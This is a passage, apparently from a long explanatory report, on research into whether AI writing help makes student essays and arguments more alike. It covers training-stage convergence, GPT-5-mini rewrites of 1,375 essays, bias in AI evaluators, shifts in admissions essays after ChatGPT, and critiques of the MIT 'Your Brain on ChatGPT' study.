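Jiang told KQED that alignment, the training meant to make answers helpful and acceptable to people, causes the similarity by favouring safe, consensus answers. The study does not settle on a cause and lists shared training data among the possibilities. Other researchers later examined models at successive stages of training and found strong convergence before preference training began.

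Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, so the models can learn the same favourites from the start. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether later training creates these favourites or only brings them out. They took a model with only basic training and taught it to follow instructions using about 1,000 examples. One example said that time is a sandwich, but the model did not learn this metaphor. When asked for a metaphor about time, it still preferred a river, which it used in 48% of its answers. But when the researchers added one example of a metaphor the model already favoured, that metaphor became the clear favourite. The model learned the sandwich metaphor only after they had repeated it five to seven times.

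Parikh's results fit this account. In each model he tested this way after only basic training, the answer most models give already ranked first among the likely candidates in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction training then raised the share of one of these models' answers that matched the common one from 23% to 54%, though part of that increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Preference training added only another four percentage points.

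How much variety preference training removes can depend on the training that came before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate stages. One version learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. This removed 62% of the original variety in meaning, and preference training removed only another 4%. The other version went on to learn from a broader mix of examples, including text from several GPT models. It had lost 38% by the end of that stage, and preference training removed a further 23% of the original variety. Both versions ended up with little more than a third of their original variety.

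Separately built models can also become alike by training on other models' output. The resulting similarity can be hard for a teacher to spot. Karouzos and colleagues found that the wording of the models' answers often stayed as varied as before, or became more varied, while their meaning narrowed. Maxwell noticed repeated phrases, but students in a class could make the same argument in different words.

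Preference training can still add to the problem, since the people who rate answers tend to favour conventional ones. Developers also use automatic evaluators, which can score far more answers than people could read. Kim and colleagues tested six, including two reward models, the kind used in preference training. In 102 debates that had both shared and unique main arguments, they checked which kind of essay each evaluator rated higher. Depending on the evaluator, essays with shared arguments were rated higher in 59–75% of debates when people wrote the essays, and in 62–72% when the models did. Only the lowest of these twelve results, 59%, could easily be due to chance.

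Five of the six evaluators also favoured the models' writing. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, these five preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates, which also matters for schools that use AI in marking. The sixth, which specialises in creative writing, had no clear preference.

A preference for common arguments isn't necessarily a mistake, since several informed people may make the same argument because it is a good one. Kim and colleagues had no independent human ratings of quality to rule this out. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 such ratings for each of 750 short answers. Automatic scores followed the human averages less closely when people disagreed, or when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is inevitable, because answers that differ little are harder to rank. But if an evaluator consistently prefers one of several equally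 good answers, a model trained on its scores will learn to give that answer more often.

### From invited writers to a class

The gap between people and models would probably be smaller in a classroom. Newspaper editors invite contributors with different jobs and opinions, and probably choose people who will disagree. Students in one class have heard the same lessons and read the same articles. If only 30% of their main arguments were unique without AI, they would have much less variety to lose. A teacher could measure this by having the class write on one question without AI and calculating the unique rate. The rate depends on sample size, so a fair comparison with the newspaper figures would use samples of five students, not the whole class of thirty.

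*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But applicants usually write about their own lives, which differ more than their reasons for supporting or opposing standardised tests do.

The models in the debate study also wrote without students, who can reject a suggestion, combine it with something from a lesson or argue against it. But in the trial about money and happiness, one light user wrote up a chatbot's list of reasons in their own words. If several classmates did the same, their essays could share most of their reasons even if none of the sentences matched.

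A distinctive argument is also not always a good one. In the cleanliness debate, the case for better handwashing is easier to support with evidence than the claim that peace comes from accepting life's messiness, and a teacher might reasonably give it a higher mark. Kim and colleagues say they measured diversity, not quality. A student who adopts the common argument may well write a better essay than she would have alone. The disadvantage appears when the class discusses the essays. If Daniel had also followed the chatbot's advice to combine tests with coursework, nobody would have raised his objection about uneven marking, which matters most for coursework.

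## What changed when AI improved 1,375 student essays

The models in the newspaper debates worked from a question or, at most, an outline of someone else's argument. Students often ask a chatbot to improve a draft they have already written, so their own claims and reasons may remain. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Keito Inoshita and a team in Japan had a model rewrite 1,375 student drafts.

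### The drafts and the instructions

Middle and high school students wrote the essays using passages supplied with the assignment. For 707 of the essays, students had to explain the advantages of limiting car use. For the other 668, they had to write to a state senator and argue for either the Electoral College (the body of electors that formally chooses the US president) or a direct popular vote. Only the letter assignment included an instruction to address counterclaims.

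GPT-5-mini rewrote every essay three times, starting from the student's original each time. For one version, it was given a vague request to improve the essay. For another, it was asked to strengthen the structure of the argument and add counterarguments. For the third, it was allowed to rewrite the essay "in your own way" and change anything. The model also wrote 1,375 essays without seeing any student's work, which brought the total, including the originals, to 6,875.

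GPT-5, a larger model from the same company, then scored each essay three times, and the researchers averaged the results. It gave 1 to 5 points for each of five features:

- argument depth, meaning the layers of reasoning between a claim and its evidence
- perspectives, meaning how many viewpoints the essay includes and how well it integrates them
- cohesion, meaning how clearly sentences and paragraphs connect
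- originality of structure, meaning how far the essay departs from a standard template
- movement between abstract claims and concrete examples

It also gave each essay 1 to 6 points for overall quality.

### The variance ratio and the homogenisation index

The researchers treated a narrower spread of scores as a sign of homogenisation. They measured the spread by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and compared it before and after rewriting in two ways:

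variance ratio = variance of the originals / variance of the rewritten essays

homogenisation index = 1 − (variance of the rewritten essays / variance of the originals)

When the model was given a vague request to improve the essays, the standard deviation for cohesion fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The variance fell from about 0.221 to 0.048, a ratio of about 4.6. The homogenisation index was 0.78, meaning that 78% of the variance disappeared. The change looks smaller in the original units, where the standard deviation fell by just over half. A negative index means that the scores spread out.

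Neither measure compares the essays with each other. Two letters can both get 4 for cohesion even if one defends the Electoral College and the other wants to abolish it. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) defines homogenisation more directly, as the average similarity between an essay and all the others on its topic.

### An uneven result

The table gives the average score for each version, with the change in variance in brackets. The changes for quality are approximate because they come from rounded standard deviations.

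| Feature | Students' originals | "Improve" | "Strengthen the argument" | "Rewrite freely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument depth | 2.13 | 3.04 (−47%) | 3.36 (+89%) | 3.05 (−52%) |
| Perspectives | 1.62 | 1.97 (+30%) | 3.43 (+4%) | 2.07 (+46%) |
| Abstract and concrete | 2.84 | 3.37 (+36%) | 3.53 (+41%) | 3.37 (+31%) |
| Cohesion | 2.64 | 4.09 (−78%) | 3.99 (−68%) | 4.15 (−69%) |
| Originality of structure | 1.51 | 1.74 (−36%) | 2.28 (−29%) | 1.87 (−52%) |
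| Quality (out of 6) | 2.69 | 4.55 (−12%) | 4.23 (−45%) | 4.74 (−35%) |

Average scores all rose, whichever instruction the AI was given. Scores converged most on cohesion, mainly because the weakest essays caught up. The researchers divided the original essays into thirds by cohesion. The vague request raised the lowest third from 2.09 to 4.07 and the highest from 3.49 to 4.12, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05.

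Scores for originality of structure converged. The 505 essays with the lowest possible score rose to an average of 1.72, while the 34 most original fell from 2.86 to 2.05. Part of that fall may be chance, since a group chosen for its extreme scores usually scores closer to the average the next time. GPT-5 rated the essays that GPT-5-mini wrote without a draft as less formulaic than the students' essays, with an average of 2.01, but gave nearly all of them the same score (the standard deviation was only 0.11). These scores cannot show whether those essays all departed from the usual template in the same way and so shared a new one.

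The researchers' most striking result is that changing the instruction reversed the direction of the change in argument depth. They suggest that a vague request leads the model to apply its own template, while a specific one leads it to respond to what each student wrote. In one essay, depth rose from 2.0 to 2.7 with the vague request and to 4.0 with the specific one.

But the essays written without a draft had almost the same depth scores as those from the specific instruction, averaging 3.37 (standard deviation 0.35) compared with 3.36 (0.37). The model produced about that much variety with no student input, so the students' drafts may account for little of the variety in the rewritten essays. Checking whether the deepest drafts became the deepest rewrites would help settle this.

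### The same counterargument in every essay

The wider spread for perspectives is limited evidence that AI made the students' views more varied, because the increase was inconsistent across topics and instructions. It came mostly from the Electoral College letters, while the car essays showed almost no change in spread. With the instruction to strengthen the argument, the change was too small to distinguish from none.

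Even a clear increase in the standard deviation would not show that the views had become more varied. Suppose four classmates each give a different reason for abolishing standardised tests, and none mentions the other side. Each essay scores 1 for perspectives, so the standard deviation is 0. A chatbot then adds the same objection to two of the essays, that tests give schools a common yardstick. Those two essays now score 2, and the standard deviation rises to 0.5. But they have become more alike, because they used to share only a conclusion and now share a counterargument too.

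The instruction to strengthen the argument produced the highest average score for perspectives, as expected, since it asked for counterarguments. A low score was not a fault in the car essays, because the assignment asked only for advantages. The researchers would have to compare the added counterarguments to find out whether they were varied, as Kim and colleagues did for the newspaper debates with their unique rate.

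In an earlier paper on the same student essays, *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) did compare claims. They had a model extract the claims from each essay, converted the claims into embeddings, and defined a claim's rarity as 1 minus its average similarity to the five most similar claims in the collection. Rarity averaged 0.170 in the students' essays and 0.037, about a fifth as much, in 1,000 essays written entirely by AI. The two groups scored nearly the same (5.09 for students and 5.16 for AI) on a measure that counted layers of reasoning and counterarguments the essay answered. AI essays can therefore include as many objections and replies as students' essays while making much more similar claims.

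This supports the worry about perspective scores only indirectly. Several older models wrote those AI essays from scratch, so the comparison cannot show how much of a student's claim remains after a rewrite. A student's odd phrasing could also make a common claim look rare.

### Related models as writer and judge

OpenAI built both the model that rewrote the essays and the one that scored them, and AI judges tend to favour text from related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), the average bias towards models from the judge's own series was 8.9%, compared with 2.8% for other series in the same family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Relative to human judgements, GPT-5 favoured the older OpenAI model's answers by 5.3 percentage points more than six unrelated judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found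 that GPT-5 favoured its own answers when scoring against a list of criteria.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), however, found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4 on tasks where models had to use software tools. But a program could calculate the correct scores for those tasks, and there is no such check on whether an essay has depth.

A bias towards AI text in GPT-5's scoring would affect the averages more than the spread. If GPT-5 gave every rewritten essay an extra half point, the average quality score would rise but the variance would stay the same. Such a bias could therefore explain part of the gain in quality without explaining why cohesion converged.

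The convergence is more vulnerable to another tendency of AI scorers, bunching their marks. *MAGIC* (2025) found that an AI system's essay scores clustered near the middle while human markers used the full range, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies with similar results. GPT-5 might give almost any well-connected essay a 4 for cohesion and rarely award a 5, even when a teacher would see differences. But its scores varied much more for the students' originals, so bunching could fully explain the convergence only if GPT-5 bunched its scores more tightly for polished essays.

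The researchers checked that GPT-5 scored consistently, and its three scores for an essay's cohesion typically varied by only about 3% of their average. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and the researchers leave comparison with human experts to future work. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that agreement between models and human markers ranged widely, though human markers also disagree with each other. For the earlier paper, Inoshita and colleagues had models from three companies rate the quality of student essays, and the average correlation between the models' ratings was only 0.25. GPT-5 may well do better, because those models were smaller and used a cruder scale, and one gave nearly every essay the same score.

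### Instruction or tool

The researchers conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not built into it. They call for schools to teach students how to write prompts, which they say matters as much as teaching writing. Their main evidence is the depth scores, since cohesion and originality of structure converged under all three instructions.

The vague request also produced about the same average scores as permission to rewrite freely, including 3.04 versus 3.05 for argument depth. If Ines just asks a chatbot to improve her essay on testing, she may get roughly what she would have got by letting it rewrite the essay freely. The specific instruction made more difference. GPT-5 gave those essays the highest scores for depth but the lowest of the three rewritten versions for quality.

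Length complicates the comparison. Essays written with the specific instruction averaged 5,111 characters, compared with 2,865 for the vague request and 3,173 for the originals. A longer essay has more room for counterarguments and supporting reasons, and AI judges tend to score longer essays higher even when they are no better. Repeating the experiment with a fixed length would show how much of the difference came from asking for a better argument.

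An experiment in which one model did all the rewriting cannot show whether the instruction matters more than the model. Abdulhai and colleagues varied both in their study of essays on self-driving cars, and both affected how much the essays changed. Instructions to complete or expand an essay changed it most. The three models cut pronouns by 40–60% when asked for a general revision and by 31–56% when asked for minimal edits. On that measure, the model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between those two instructions.

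### Raising the floor

Some convergence is welcome, as when every student in a class learns to spell. Inoshita's team argues that allowing AI does little harm when the purpose of an assignment is to practise connecting paragraphs, because the essays converge on the cohesion that teachers want. They recommend restricting AI when students are supposed to find their own way of organising an argument.

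Studies of other writers and of people at work also suggest that AI can help weaker performers most. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compared students who used older and newer models to write in English as a foreign language. Among the lower-ranked students, those with newer models often had average scores nearly twice as high as those with older ones. In one workplace experiment reviewed in *AI and jobs* (2025), the weakest consultants gained most from GPT-4, but the consultants' answers also became less varied. In another experiment, some of the strongest students did worse with AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

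Improving an essay's quality need not make its claims less original. In their earlier paper, Inoshita and colleagues report a correlation of −0.67 between quality and claim rarity, and suggest that coherent arguments are easier to build from common claims. That figure appears to combine the AI essays, which had nearly perfect quality scores and very common claims, with the students' essays, which had lower quality and rarer claims. Combining two groups that differ so much would produce a correlation of about −0.65 even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that a student who writes more coherently must have less original ideas.

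No student took part in the rewriting, so the higher scores are for the model's versions. The researchers acknowledge that students might reject some of the changes, but add that a longer exchange could also bring an essay closer to what the model usually writes. They describe the vague request as the most common way students use AI, though the students in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey more often used AI to explain concepts.

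A trial with real students found much smaller effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write about 500 words on it in up to 35 minutes. They randomly allowed some students to use AI. AI access raised essay quality by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 4.1 for the vague request in the rewriting study. The average similarity between essays was 0.788 without AI and only 0.003 higher with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

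Much of the gap probably comes from how students used the chatbot. Of those who used AI, 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and their essays were barely better than the control group's. The 9% who had AI do the work for them used it in the way closest to the rewriting study, and their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the control group's. This comparison is rough because students chose how to use AI and only a handful were in the 9%. The similarity result is also limited, because all the students had an introductory reading on their topic, which may have made their essays alike from the start, and because a score based on whole texts can miss a change in the reasons students give.

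The trial also gives less support to the idea that AI helps weaker students most. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that students with higher grades and admissions test scores tended to gain more on tests of what they had learned about the topic. AI could therefore narrow the gap between students' essays while widening the gap in their knowledge. AI may not raise marks, either. In the computing course described in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), using AI on a second essay had no clear effect on its mark after the researchers accounted for the mark on the first. Students who did well on the first essay were still the most likely to do well on the second.

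## Real student writing before and after ChatGPT

Collections of submitted work show what students hand in outside experiments. Universities were already storing application essays and coursework when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and several teams have compared student writing from before and after that date.

Student essays written before and after ChatGPT's release may differ for reasons other than ChatGPT. The pandemic had disrupted the schooling of Americans who applied to university in 2023 and 2024, and many universities had made admissions tests optional, which affected who applied. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in a case against Harvard. Any of these changes could alter what applicants write about themselves. To narrow down the cause, researchers can check whether the writing was already changing before the release, or have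 AI rewrite old essays and see whether the results resemble the new ones.

Most of these collections also don't record who used AI, so an average for the later essays combines users with non-users. Suppose a third of students used AI and it raised their vocabulary scores by 0.3 points. The average would rise by 0.1, the same as if every student's score had risen by 0.1 without AI.

### More varied words, more similar ideas

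The largest comparison uses personal statements, the short essays about themselves that applicants send to American universities. The project has changed its title as it has grown. *Impersonal Statements* first covered 83,160 applicants, and a later version covered more than 160,000 essays. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* used statements from 372,793 applicants to four universities. The current version, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, reports the same number of applicants.

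The researchers measured variety separately for words, for the ideas within an essay, and for whole essays compared with each other. An essay can be varied on one measure and repetitive on another. One applicant might write, "I lost the final and learned resilience. Defeat taught me to persevere. Failure, I discovered, builds fortitude." She hardly repeats a word, but all three sentences make the same point. Another might write, "My grandmother kept bees. My grandmother kept every letter she received. My grandmother kept quiet about the war." He starts every sentence with the same words but says three different things. The first applicant would score higher on a count of distinct words, and the second would score higher on a comparison of the sentences' meanings.

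After ChatGPT's release, applicants used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay became closer in meaning, and so did the essays themselves. The team concluded that neither pre-existing trends nor the pandemic explained these changes.

Those checks can't account for everything that happened after 2022, but the team also ran controlled experiments. In the one To Vima describes, students uploaded admissions essays they had written before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to generate new ones. In both cases, the wording became more varied but the ideas became less varied. A court ruling or a change in who applied can't explain that, because the students were the same people before and after.

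Variety among the essays fell less when AI revised students' work than when it generated new essays, which is unsurprising because a revision starts from something the student wrote. Winthrop, in *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*, objects to the idea that students can safely use chatbots for brainstorming as long as they do the writing themselves. The result gives her some support, but it isn't a direct test, because nobody in the comparison took only ideas from AI and then wrote alone.

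The researchers found that the later essays were less varied, but many of them could still be original, so Winthrop goes too far when she says that they "lacked truly creative ideas". With 372,793 applicants, a change can also be statistically clear and still too small for a reader to notice.

Readers rated the later essays as more creative. According to To Vima, the variety of an essay's words predicted experts' creativity ratings better than the variety of its ideas or its distinctness from other essays. This may be because a reader of a single essay about resilience can't know that hundreds of others make the same point. But human and AI raters still preferred varied words when they considered many essays together.

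Moon and colleagues offer another explanation. In essays that people wrote themselves, varied words and varied ideas tended to go together, so a rich vocabulary was a reasonable sign of an inventive writer. In AI writing, the association was weaker or reversed. Admissions readers who learned to rely on this sign from years of reading applicants' own prose would now apply it to AI writing, where it doesn't work.

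Moon told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that adding creativity scores for half a million application essays to admissions test results had improved predictions of academic success. The creativity scores also depended much less on family background than the test results did. If AI can raise creativity scores by varying an essay's vocabulary, they may become worse predictors, and universities would lose a measure that was relatively fair to poorer applicants.

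The shift in words and ideas was strongest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. They may have used AI more, or their writing may have differed more from a model's usual style, like that of the Indian writers whose descriptions of festivals came to resemble an outsider's. The Supreme Court's ruling may also explain the shift, since it gave minority applicants a particular reason to reconsider how they wrote about their backgrounds.

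### What each further essay adds

Similarity matters more to someone who reads thousands of essays than to someone who reads two. Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, therefore proposed a measure called the diversity growth rate, which is the amount of new material that each further essay adds to a pool. A simple version counts ideas by hand:

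growth rate = (ideas in the whole pool − ideas in the first essay) / (number of essays − 1)

In the essays on standardised tests that Ines, Daniel and Farah wrote without AI, for example, each student contributes two ideas. Ines argues that test practice crowds out other subjects and that inspectors can compare schools. Daniel argues that teachers mark unevenly and that pupils who have a bad day could resit. Farah says that tests reveal difficulties teachers miss, but that a score shouldn't decide a child's next school. The pool of ideas grows from two to four to six, so the rate is (6 − 2) / 2, or 2 new ideas per additional essay.

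Now suppose a chatbot writes three essays on the same question. The first says that tests provide a common yardstick and favour families who can pay for coaching. The second repeats the point about coaching and adds that tests narrow teaching. The third repeats the points about narrow teaching and the yardstick. The two later essays add only one idea to the first essay's two, so the rate is (3 − 2) / 2, or 0.5.

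Each of the six essays contains two ideas, so a teacher who judged them one at a time would see no difference in variety. The difference grows as more essays are pooled. With two essays each, the students have one more distinct idea than the chatbot, and with three essays each, they have three more.

Moon, Green and Kushlev found this pattern in three preregistered studies of 2,200 admissions essays, and the gap between human and GPT-4 essays widened as more essays were included. Apeejay News' *AI essays less diverse than student writing* reports that the human essays, written between 2018 and 2022, added two to eight times as much diversity as the GPT-4 essays. When the researchers tried creative prompts, different settings and step-by-step reasoning, individual essays became more original but the gap remained. Similarly, the five models in the newspaper debates still shared arguments when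 asked for variety.

Winthrop quotes only the top of that range, "up to eight times more new ideas". Even the lower figure probably overstates the effect of applicants using AI themselves, because GPT-4 wrote from the admissions questions without a real applicant's memories. A student who tells a chatbot about her grandmother's bees gives it material that few other essays in the pool will contain, even if the chatbot uses it to make a familiar point about patience. The comparison shows what would happen to the pool if applicants handed over the whole task, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

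### Who used AI, and who got in

If AI makes good writing help cheap, poorer students should have the most to gain, because they are the least likely to have a tutor or a paid essay coach. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, looked for evidence of this in 81,663 applications to a highly selective American engineering school over five admissions cycles ending in 2023–24. They counted applicants who received an application fee waiver for financial need as lower-income and everyone else as higher-income.

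Applicants answered one of eight essay questions. Only 2,149 essays, fewer than 3%, responded to the question about challenging a belief or idea, the closest to an argumentative essay. Most applicants wrote about personal growth, their background, an obstacle they had faced or a topic of their own choice. Changes in these essays, or in the larger collection of personal statements, can't show whether students now defend the same claims for the same reasons.

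Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so Lee and colleagues estimated it. They had GPT-4o answer the questions that 29,232 earlier applicants had answered, then used both sets of essays to build a detector that estimates from wording what share of a text came from AI. Essays from before ChatGPT's release still scored about 3–5% on average, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular applicant used AI. The researchers use the scores only to compare groups.

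| | Lower-income applicants | Higher-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated AI text, 2023–24 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| No detectable AI text, 2023–24 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| More than 13% estimated AI text, 2023–24 | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, earlier cycles | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, 2023–24 | 12.3% | 26.3% |

About the same proportion of lower-income applicants and other applicants had no detectable AI text, so the groups differed mainly in how heavily the rest used AI. Lower-income applicants were about 21% more likely to be among the heaviest users. Lee and colleagues give 28% in their discussion, but that is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

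*Who Uses ChatGPT for College Essays* (Thacker, 2026) reports a survey with the opposite result. Among 523 teenage applicants, 22% of those from households with incomes under $50,000 said they had used AI on their application essays, compared with 40% of those from households with incomes of $75,000 to $100,000. Thacker was writing for GradPilot, a company that offers AI detection and scoring for such essays, but the survey came from the research organisation Foundry10. Both results could be right, because the survey counts anyone who says they used AI, even if only for ideas, while the detector responds to AI wording. Poorer teenagers who apply to a selective engineering school may also differ from poorer applicants in general.

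The writing of lower- and higher-income applicants became more alike. In 2020, lower-income applicants used shorter words than higher-income applicants, and their essays scored as easier to read. By 2024 the two groups' averages were nearly equal, mostly because the lower-income essays had changed. The gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, perhaps because of coaching or shared preparation materials, but it narrowed faster after 2023.

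Lee and colleagues call this homogenisation, though two groups' averages can converge without individual essays becoming more alike. If one group's average word length rises from 4.5 letters to 4.7 and the other's stays at 4.7, each group may still contain as wide a range of writers as before. The convergence was also incomplete, since among applicants with detectable AI text, the lower-income group's essays were 3.2% shorter and had 4.3% fewer distinct words.

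The direction of the change fits what researchers know about AI prose. A 2024 study by Alvero and colleagues compared AI-generated application essays with student-written ones, including 143,156 by 35,789 Latino applicants to the University of California, according to GradPilot. The California essays date from 2016–17, so AI can't have influenced them. The AI essays most resembled those of male students from more privileged backgrounds, and varied less in features such as the use of verbs. Accepting a chatbot's suggestions may therefore change a poorer applicant's writing more than a wealthy applicant's.

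If plainer prose had been holding lower-income applicants back, convergence should have helped them. Instead, the admissions gap widened. Lee and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's so that anything affecting both groups equally drops out:

(12.3 − 12.9) − (26.3 − 23.6) = −3.3 percentage points

A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and other characteristics. But the method assumes the groups would have followed the same course without ChatGPT, and they had already diverged in 2022, before its release, probably because of test-optional admissions. The Supreme Court's ruling also took effect in the same admissions cycle that AI use rose. The researchers therefore don't claim that AI widened the gap.

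They also found that applicants with more estimated AI text were less likely to succeed, particularly if they had lower incomes. Compared with similar applicants who had no detectable AI text, those with 13% AI text had odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) about 22% lower in the lower-income group and 11% lower in the higher-income group.

The penalty looks twice as large for poorer applicants on one scale, but it is about the same for both groups in percentage points. If each applicant would otherwise have had her group's average chance, the lower-income applicant's chance falls from 12.3% to about 9.9% and the higher-income applicant's from 26.3% to about 24%, a loss of a little over two points each. The loss is still more serious for the poorer applicant because it is about a fifth of the chance she had.

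These applicants may have been rejected for reasons other than using AI. Applicants with less to say, or less time to say it, may both rely on AI and write weaker applications, and grades and test scores capture only part of that. Readers might also distrust polished prose from applicants whose school or background leads them to expect plainer writing. Adjusting for 11 features of the text reduced the extra penalty by only 7.1%, so differences in measurable style explained little of it. Lee and colleagues suggest sending admissions readers applications that differ only in the amount of AI help, which would show whether readers respond to it.

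### Ten years of psychology reports

Coursework is more typical of student writing than personal statements are. *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* covers 4,820 reports that 2,000 psychology undergraduates wrote between 2016 and 2025. According to the University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished*, the researchers studied changes across whole cohorts and did not try to identify which students had used AI.

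After 2022 the reports became more formal and used a wider vocabulary. Their tone also became more positive, whatever they were about. A student whose experiment had failed might once have written that the training did not improve memory, and might now describe the same result as offering valuable insight into the limits of training. Matthew Mak, the study's first author, worries that AI could be making students' voices more alike. He also suggests that constant exposure to cheerful text may make students less critical, though the study didn't test that.

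To see whether AI could have produced these changes, the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite reports from before its release. The rewrites shifted in the same directions as the students' later work. Students may have pasted in ChatGPT's text or picked up its style from reading it, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

Mak and his colleague Lukasz Walasek also tracked words that ChatGPT tends to overuse. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) reports that the use of eight such words, including "pivotal", "underscore" and "delve", rose sharply between 2023 and 2024. In 2025 words such as "delve" became much rarer again. The researchers suggest that students had learned to remove them. Newer models may also use them less. The fall doesn't mean students had given up AI, because the share of British undergraduates who used it for assessed work was still rising.

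The wider vocabulary at Warwick matches the change in the personal statements, but other student writing does not show it. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) examines answers from online courses, where "delve" and "foster" became about ten times as common but the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, fell from 0.617 to 0.577. This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because words such as "the" and "of" recur, so longer answers could have lowered it without any loss of vocabulary.

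In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates, access to AI had no clear effect on the variety of words in an essay or on how closely essays followed the assigned reading. The researchers suggest that open-ended questions allow many reasonable answers, so students with AI need not converge. But the ideas in personal statements did converge, even though personal statements are at least as open-ended. A more likely explanation is that most students in the trial used AI only lightly.

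Marks and examiners' feedback on the psychology reports stayed much the same throughout. The Warwick team takes this as a sign that examiners still mark mainly for reasoning and interpretation, which better prose doesn't change. That would also explain the contrast with the personal statements, where raters judged creativity and rewarded varied words. But marks could have stayed level because examiners raised their expectations as everyone's prose improved. Having examiners mark a mixture of old and new reports without knowing the dates could help settle which explanation is right.

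## Whether the effect remains when the AI is gone

To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to see what students can write, remember or believe without the AI, because similar essays alone don't establish whether students think alike or could argue on their own.

### Four months of essays at MIT

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues made the best-known attempt to test this in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 of them with a chatbot, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former chatbot users wrote unaided and former unaided writers used the chatbot. The four sessions were spread over four months.

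Kosmyna and colleagues report that essays within each group used similar phrases, covered similar topics, and named similar people and places. Because this was true of every group, it doesn't by itself show that the chatbot made essays more alike.

The groups differed more clearly in what they remembered. Chatbot users struggled to quote their own essays accurately and felt the least ownership of them. But people find it hard to recite sentences they didn't write. If Ines had pasted in the chatbot's sentence about coaching, she might have forgotten the wording but still been able to explain why coaching makes tests unfair.

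The researchers used the EEG recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. Unaided writers had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, search engine users came next, and chatbot users had the weakest. In the fourth session, former chatbot users had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands, even though they were now writing unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as under-engagement. They use the term "cognitive debt" for the harm they suspect follows later when a writer saves effort now.

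### What the critics found

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in their critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that a study with this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the 80% chance that many researchers accept would require about 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. Only 18 people completed the session that matters most here, and some comparisons of essays on a single topic used two to four essays per group.

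The critics also question the brain results. Kosmyna's team appears to have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if the groups did not differ, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50 "significant" differences. Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether the team had consistently corrected for this. Weaker connectivity also does not necessarily mean less thought, since it could reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation.

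For the fourth session, the results section reports that former chatbot users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just switched to the chatbot, but the discussion section reports the opposite. If the results section is right, the former users' trouble with quoting may have largely disappeared once they wrote their own sentences.

The fourth session also had no control group that kept the same tool while writing on a familiar topic. The former chatbot users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had already done so three times. Any remaining difference between the groups could come from this gap in practice rather than from the chatbot damaging an ability people already had.

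Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as unaided writers. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that handing more work to a tool always creates more cognitive debt. The result also suggests that composing the sentences matters more for recall than finding the information without help. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the answers.

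Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's weakness is partly conceptual and that better statistics alone would not fix it. The study's researchers warn that it was small and that its conclusions may not extend beyond essay writing, according to Refractor. The MIT Media Lab's head of communications told the website that the lab doesn't give interviews about research that hasn't been peer-reviewed or formally published. A randomised experiment described in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* would add evidence on college students' analytical writing, but the published protocol describes only the plan.

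### Taking the assistant away

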